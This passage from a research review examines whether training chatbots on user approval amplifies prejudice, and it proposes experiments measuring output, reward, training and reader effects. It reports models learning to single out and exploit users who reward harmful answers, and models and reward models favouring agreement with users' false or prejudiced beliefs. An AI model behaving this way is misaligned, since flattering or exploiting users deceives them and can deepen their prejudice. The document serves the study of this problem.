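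The same problems appeared with Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed the ratings to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of people who give such ratings, but not how many real users would give them or how clearly they would reveal themselves.

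### Advertisements trained on real clicks

Meta has trained a model on the behavior of real audiences. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a version of the small Llama 2 Chat model that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser enters a text, AdLlama suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which ones to run.

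The researchers trained the reward model on older advertisements written by people. Advertisers often try several texts with the same picture and target audience, which gave the researchers about 7 million pairs that differed only in wording. In each pair, they labelled the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as preferred. The reward model learned to predict these labels, but it was right on only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

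The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scored highly, while penalizing very long texts and large departures from the original model. When training went on too long, scores continued to rise but the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore chose an earlier version, guided by a second reward model and a small number of human judgments.

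Meta tested AdLlama from February to April 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad variations. It randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% for the others. The 95% interval for this difference runs from less than 1% to about 13%, so AdLlama probably did raise click-through rates, but it is uncertain by how much.

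Some of the increase may have come from having more ad variations, rather than from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 for the others, although the number of separate ads was about the same. This gave Meta's system, which favours the variations that perform best, more to choose from. The extra variations also suggest that advertisers liked AdLlama's text, which could not run without their approval.

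Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within each training pair to the wording. But two texts with the same target audience may reach different people, because Meta's algorithm determines who sees each one. In the earlier trial of personalized advertisements on Meta's platforms, changing the text changed the ratio of men to women who saw the advertisement. A text built on a stereotype about women might get more clicks partly because the algorithm showed it to different people. The reward model would then learn to give higher scores to texts that use the stereotype, even if the stereotype made them no more persuasive to any individual.

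Nobody knows whether this happened, because the researchers did not report whether AdLlama's texts contained more stereotypes or more false claims than the other model's. They also did not measure what readers believed afterwards. They used clicks as a substitute for purchases, which were too rare to give a reliable signal. They list creativity, tone and the variety of advertisements on the platform as topics for future work.

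A newer system at the Chinese search company Baidu does include accuracy in the reward. In *Interactor*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write descriptions for search advertisements, rewarding it for predicted clicks, useful information and consistency with the advertiser's web page. Other models point out mistakes in a draft, and the model revises it. One draft for electric pianos promised free shipping, which the advertiser's page did not mention, and the revision removed the promise.

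Making the descriptions more accurate barely reduced predicted clicks. In tests, 87.2% of the final descriptions were consistent with the advertiser's page, up from 79.8% of the drafts just before them, while the predicted click-through rate fell from 12.5% to 12.4%. The tests used the same criteria for consistency as the training, which may exaggerate the improvement, but human evaluators also rated the new system's descriptions higher than the previous system's. Baidu has used the new system since late May 2026, after it raised advertising revenue by 0.74% in a trial with more than 140,000 advertisers.

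The model received no information about users' age or gender, and a separate filter deletes text that breaks Baidu's content rules. Wei and colleagues do not report how the model or the filter handles stereotypes. The consistency check would catch an invented discount, but it would allow a stereotype already on the advertiser's page.

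## What the cases share and how to measure selection for prejudice

Most studies so far measured persuasion or agreement. Very few measured prejudice, as the table of the main cases shows. In the table, "told" means the model only received instructions, and "trained" means someone changed the model itself.

| Case | Prior used | Optimized for | People | Outcome | Prejudice measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
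| Salvi and colleagues | Guessed from six personal details | Persuasion (told) | Real | Opinion change | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British study | Participant's opinion and reasons | Persuasion (told, trained, selected) | Real | Opinion change | No |
| Islam | Model's assumptions about age and sex | Persuasion (told) | None | Wording | Only stereotypes about readers |
| Roy | View in a real comment | Agreement (told) | Invented users | Biased replies | Yes, in the text |
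| Bisbee and colleagues | Persona's politics | Nothing added | Simulated | Agreement, facts, recommendations | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Participant's side of a conflict | Agreement (told) | Real | Ratings, willingness to make up | No |
| Batista and Griffiths | Participant's guess at a rule | Fitting examples (told) | Real | Discovery, confidence | No |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Participant's leaning | Agreement (told) | Real | Choices, confidence | No |
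| OpenAI's April 2025 update | Users' own beliefs | Approval and other rewards (trained) | Real | Approval, use | No |
| El and Zou | Characters' preferences | Majority votes (trained) | Mostly simulated | Votes won, false claims | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Each user's wishes | User ratings (trained) | Simulated | Harmful behaviour | No |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Beliefs about the other party | Portraying that party (told) | Real | Warmth, choice of partner | Hostility to a party |

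Roy told a model to agree and then measured prejudice in its replies, in a study with no human readers. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured hostility in real people, but their chatbot was meant to reduce it. Neither study trained a model on what users liked.

### What researchers have tested for agreement but not for prejudice

Training a model on approval can make people more prejudiced only if the model sometimes gives answers that fit a user's prejudice, those answers earn higher rewards, training makes them more common, and reading them increases people's prejudice.

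Studies provide evidence of each link for agreement in general. All 21 models in the Brazilian test moved towards the user's politics. People rated agreeable chatbots above disapproving ones, and reward models sometimes scored agreement with a false belief above a correction. Shapira and colleagues found that choosing the highest-scoring answers made agreement more common wherever the reward favoured it, and Rathje and colleagues found that validating chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. However, this evidence comes from different models, users and topics, and none of the studies in the table traced a single signal from ratings to its effect on readers.

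*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a complete test for prejudice. It examined two collections of human choices between images, the reward models trained on them, and a video model before and after tuning with those reward models. The prompts didn't describe the person, as in "a person is baking cookies". The human choices strongly favoured white people, the reward models amplified this preference, and the tuned video model reproduced it. Tuning with a reward model that preferred men or women shifted the videos towards the preferred gender.

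This is good evidence that a social bias can pass from human ratings into a model's output. But Cai and colleagues measured who appeared on screen, not whether the videos matched a particular viewer's prejudice or changed anyone's views.

A test of the whole chain for chatbots would need four stages, one each for output, reward, training and effect. It could start with output, which is the easiest to measure.

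### Output: the same question from two users

Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether immigrants commit more crime than people born in the country. Their messages are identical except that Ben says he thinks most immigrants are criminals, while the other person says she thinks most are law-abiding. Researchers would collect many answers to each message and compare how often they support Ben's belief. If 12% of the answers to him and 3% of the answers to her support it, the difference of 9 percentage points measures how much the model follows the user's belief.

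Most people do not state a prejudice so plainly. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes a way to imply one. A language model rewrites exam questions as messages from a user who holds a stereotype, and is instructed to use generalizations or mistaken explanations instead of slurs. The rewriting must not change the logic of the question, so the correct answer stays the same. Because extra text can distract a model, a fair comparison would also need versions of the questions with equally long remarks about something harmless.

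Ben has to state the belief as his own, because if he says "a report found that immigrants commit more crime", the test would partly measure deference to reports. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models wrong answers to trivia questions, attributed either to a "verified source" or to a user claiming expertise. In seven of the models, the source changed 45% to 88% of the answers they otherwise got right, and in most models it had more influence than the user. In three open models, removing the internal signal associated with the source reduced agreement with the source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, and agreement with the user by much less.

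The comparison also needs a baseline, and a prompt that leaves out the user's belief is not a neutral one. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans. When the prompt didn't mention the user's politics, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model. It rose only to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

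Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models to guess who was asking the questions when the prompt didn't identify the person. The models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their guesses, often because of the multiple-choice format. On the 30 most divisive questions, they guessed 75% of the time that this person wanted to hear the answer Democrats prefer. These guesses may not reveal what produced the models' answers to the questions, but they fit the other results. Introducing the person as an academic studying AI changed those answers very little.

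A bare question about immigrants and crime may similarly look like a test for bias, and a model may answer it more carefully than it would answer Ben. Comparing Ben with several ordinary people is therefore better than comparing him with a question that doesn't describe who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel described the person as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers changed far less than they did for the Republican. Questions in everyday prose would also look less like a survey.

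An introduction such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" might also work as an instruction, leading a model to answer as a Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this explains everything, because the models that leaned furthest left shifted the most to the right. But that would also happen if all six models were imitating a conservative, since the ones furthest left had the furthest to move. In a test for prejudice, Ben should mention his belief in passing and ask for the facts, so that nothing in his prompt suggests he wants an imitation.

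Researchers could also ask the model what it assumes about Ben. Before replying to requests for advice, models in *Social Priors* (2026) rated from 0 to 1 how much the user was seeking validation or objectivity. One model, which the researchers call antisocial, assumed more often that users wanted validation, but it was no more sycophantic than the others. Such ratings may help explain a result, but researchers would still need to measure the answers themselves.

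### Separating prejudice from justified agreement

An answer can agree with Ben about a group without being prejudiced. If he says that men commit most murders, the chatbot should agree. The questions should therefore include true claims about groups as well as false ones. A model that agrees with Ben on both kinds is probably following him, while one that rejects both is giving inaccurate answers to avoid the subject.

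People and models may both find this distinction hard. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) discusses an experiment in which participants learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. Someone then said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Most participants (93%) thought the two were equally likely to be doctors, and they gave the speaker low marks for fairness, intelligence and even accuracy. GPT-4o and Claude also gave the speaker low marks, and Claude mostly chose the lowest possible rating.

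But the speaker could be right. If most doctors are men, and performing surgery does not quite prove that someone is a doctor, the man is slightly more likely to be one. The statement may still be unkind or unhelpful. Researchers should ask separately whether a claim is true, whether it applies a group average to an individual, and whether it expresses hostility, because a judge asked only whether an answer is prejudiced can mix these questions up.

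It also helps to compare the model's reply to Ben with its judgment of the same claim when it isn't replying to him. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged opinions independently and then replied to the users who held them. When replying to users, a Llama model shifted to partial agreement in 47% of cases where it had disagreed on its own, and to full agreement in 40% of cases where it had partly agreed. If a model rejects a claim about immigrants when it judges the claim alone but supports it for Ben, it is adapting its answer to him. If it supports the claim both times, the model itself is biased.

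Someone then has to score thousands of answers, and language models are the cheapest judges. These judges can differ widely in their verdicts, as Roy's did. Cai and colleagues found that individual models were often unstable when identifying gender and ethnicity in videos, so they combined the verdicts of three. Voting removes some erratic mistakes, but not those that all three models share. Human raters should therefore check a sample of answers for each kind of prejudice, without knowing which user received each answer. Their agreement with the models should be measured separately for each kind, because OpenAI's judge matched people well on gender stereotypes but poorly on some racial ones.

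### Reward: whether the score depends on the user's belief

To find out whether the reward favours prejudice, researchers could write two answers to Ben's question, one supporting his belief and one correcting it, and measure the reward gap between them. But a gap in favour of the supporting answer might only mean that it is better written. To rule this out, the same two answers can be scored again as replies to the woman who thinks most immigrants are law-abiding:

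Effect of the belief = reward gap for Ben − reward gap for her

Suppose the supporting answer scores 0.3 higher than the other answer for Ben and 0.4 lower for her. The effect of the belief is 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7. Accuracy and style cannot explain this effect, because the texts are the same both times. How training changes the answers Ben receives depends on his own gap of 0.3, so researchers need to report both 0.7 and 0.3.

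Accuracy and style could still explain part of Ben's own gap. To prevent this, some pairs of answers should contain only true facts and match in tone and length. One answer might describe a burglary by an immigrant and the other a similar burglary by someone born in the country. A preference for the first would be a preference for selected evidence, which a check for false statements would miss.

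Existing tests of reward models leave out the user's belief. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 16 dedicated reward models on short texts with two possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Twelve models significantly preferred the stereotypical continuation for gender and twelve for occupations, while none preferred the opposite for either. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven its opposite.

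Averages can hide such preferences. Skywork-8B, a leading model, chose the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 43% of those about race, yet its rate across all pairs was 51%, which looks almost neutral. Different tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in sentences about occupations, yet it chose the gender stereotype in 67% of the pairs of continuations.

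A reward model can also avoid stereotypes by favoring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a sensible but stereotyped one 56% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to continue the text, the rate fell to about 13%. A test of whether a reward model favors prejudice should therefore include an irrelevant answer and more than one wording of the prompt.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also found stereotypes in older reward models, though they varied from model to model. One of its tests offers a useful way to control for accuracy. A Christian and a Muslim are both seen running from an explosion, and the question is who planted the bomb. In one version the Christian confesses, and in the other nothing settles the matter, so the correct answer is "unknown". Adding Ben's belief to both versions would show whether a reward model favors answers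 that match his belief even when the evidence contradicts them, or only when the evidence is inconclusive.

Newer reward models still favour answers that agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including some of the best available, on factual questions. It kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models gave the highest score to an answer that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. The same filter would suit a test for prejudice, because it removes questions that the reward model gets wrong even without a suggestion.

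Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by identifying a direction in the reward model's internal activity that correlated with agreement and subtracting it. Similar corrections reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but this one reduced agreement with wrong suggestions only by also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. A correction for prejudice could similarly make a reward model give true statements about groups lower scores.

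### Who gives the ratings, and in what state

The results for human ratings are mixed. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), raters were more likely to reject the more toxic of two answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes from public chatbot comparison websites did little to encourage less harmful answers, while other collections of ratings did encourage them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that user messages associated with positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones.

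Toxicity is a poor measure of prejudice, because an insult may not mention a group and a polite answer can repeat a stereotype. Still, the results suggest that the reward gap a company gets could depend on whose ratings it uses. A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to raters who share Ben's belief and raters who reject it, and would have some of them ask the question themselves. This could show whether people reward prejudice in general or only their own.

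A rater's preferences may also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. This is still a hypothesis, as they have no data from raters yet, but they calculate how large the effect could be. If 20% of labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for that kind of answer rises by 3 points. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12.

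More labels would not remove such a shift, because it pushes in one direction. Shared working conditions could also make the results look more certain than they are. In one of their examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Nobody knows whether tiredness or distress makes raters more tolerant of prejudice or less. Researchers could find out by randomizing the order of the questions, recording what each rater had already read, and comparing how raters judge the same pairs early and late in a shift.

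### Training: three copies of one model

A reward gap shows only what training could amplify, so researchers would also need to test what changes during training. They could train three copies of one model on the same questions and for the same amount of training. They would reward the first for approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, and the second for engagement, such as return visits. They would reward the third for meeting a checked standard, such as whether an answer about crime agrees with official statistics and reports them fairly. A fourth copy, trained on randomly shuffled approval labels, would show how much the model changes from further training alone.

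The researchers would save versions, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training and run the output test on each. If prejudice rose only in the approval and engagement copies, that would suggest those signals caused the rise. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because two copies trained in the same way can turn out differently.

The formula in Shapira and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers support a user's prejudice, and each scores exactly 1 point higher than every other answer. With optimization pressure β = 1, their share becomes:

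(0.02 × 2.72) / (0.02 × 2.72 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.0544 / 1.0344 ≈ 5.3%

With β = 5, the share of prejudiced answers would be about 75%. But a gap of 1 is large, since it means raters choose the prejudiced answer 73% of the time. If they choose it 56% of the time, the gap is only 0.24, and with β = 1 the share rises from 2% to about 2.5%. If raters usually reject prejudiced answers, the gap is negative and training makes those answers rarer.

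The calculation assumes the standard scale for rewards. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that each reward model has its own scale, so a raw difference of 1 may be large in one model and trivial in another.

Small increases take many answers to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation. With that many answers, a real difference of this size has an 80% chance of being statistically significant (80% power). For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is how often it happens. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5.3% takes about 530 answers from each checkpoint, but a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes nearly 13,000. A model can write 13,000 answers quickly, but human raters would struggle to check them all.

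A large change among a few users could also barely move the average. An overall rate of 2% might mean that the model supports prejudice in 40% of its answers to one user in twenty and never does so with anyone else. With the same gap of 1 and β = 1, training would raise the 40% to about 64%, but the overall rate would only rise from 2% to 3.2%. Williams and colleagues saw a chatbot learn to single out a small group in this way, so every checkpoint needs separate results for users who express a prejudice, as well as results for all users.

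### Effect: what happens to the reader

To test whether the answers affect prejudice, researchers would randomly assign people to talk with one of the trained models or with none, then measure their prejudice. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on hostility between political parties. In it, 1,983 Americans discussed an issue with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them.

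The outcome was how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with the gap among people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them, the gap was 5.3 points smaller when a chatbot from the other party agreed and about 3 points smaller when a chatbot from either party disagreed. At least four weeks later, the differences between these groups were no longer significant.

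Conversations that challenged people's expectations about the parties reduced hostility more, but participants found them less satisfying. A company that trained its AI to maximise satisfaction might therefore favour conversations that reduce hostility less.

However, every participant talked about politics with a chatbot, so the 5.3 points could mean that agreement from the other party reduced hostility, that agreement from one's own party increased it, or both. A test of whether a chatbot makes people more prejudiced has to distinguish these possibilities, which requires a comparison group that has no chat.

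The control group also has to answer the same questions about immigrants as everyone else. In the experiment by Jeboda and colleagues, even participants who went on to chat about technology first read a short text about immigration and were invited, like everyone else, to give their view on it, so raising the subject could not explain differences between the groups. A second control group that chats about something harmless would show whether talking to a machine matters in itself. It may not be essential, since a chat about pets and a video game had nearly the same result in Lira Luttges and colleagues' study.

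Prejudice takes several forms, so one question is not enough to measure it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two established psychological concepts. Ambivalent sexism includes both hostile and benevolent attitudes towards women, and the benevolent kind can sound like a compliment. Symbolic racism is the belief that Black people violate traditional American values such as individualism and discipline. A chatbot could strengthen either without using an insult. Someone who would never admit to disliking a group might still agree with statements that express these attitudes. Participants' behaviour is also worth measuring, such as whom they choose to work with or give money to.

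The number of people needed depends on how small an effect matters. In the British study, personal information added 0.43 points to persuasion. If training on approval had an average effect on prejudice of that size, and people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, each group would need:

16 × 25² / 0.43² ≈ 54,000 people

If the standard deviation were 20 points, close to what Lira Luttges and colleagues observed for warmth, the number would be about 35,000. Measuring prejudice before the chat as well as after would also lower the number, from 54,000 to about 19,500 if the two measurements had a correlation of 0.8.

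As with tailoring, though, the average could hide an effect of 4.3 points on one person in ten, here those who already hold the prejudice. An experiment that recruited only those people would need about 540 in each group. This is by far the cheapest way to look for confirmation, and it tests the people at greatest risk. Testing whether a chatbot gives prejudices to people who had none would require a separate sample.

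A single conversation may also be too short to show the effect. If confirmation works through repetition, as in Chandra and colleagues' model, the effect should grow as people return to the subject. A trial the size of Kalla's eight-week one, with about 1,050 people in each of three groups, could reliably detect an effect of about 3 points if the standard deviation were 25.

Such a trial would risk making participants more prejudiced. Researchers would need to watch for this during the trial, stop if it happened, and correct any false claims afterwards. Correction worked for conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments, but it may not work for dislike of a group, so researchers should test participants again some weeks later.
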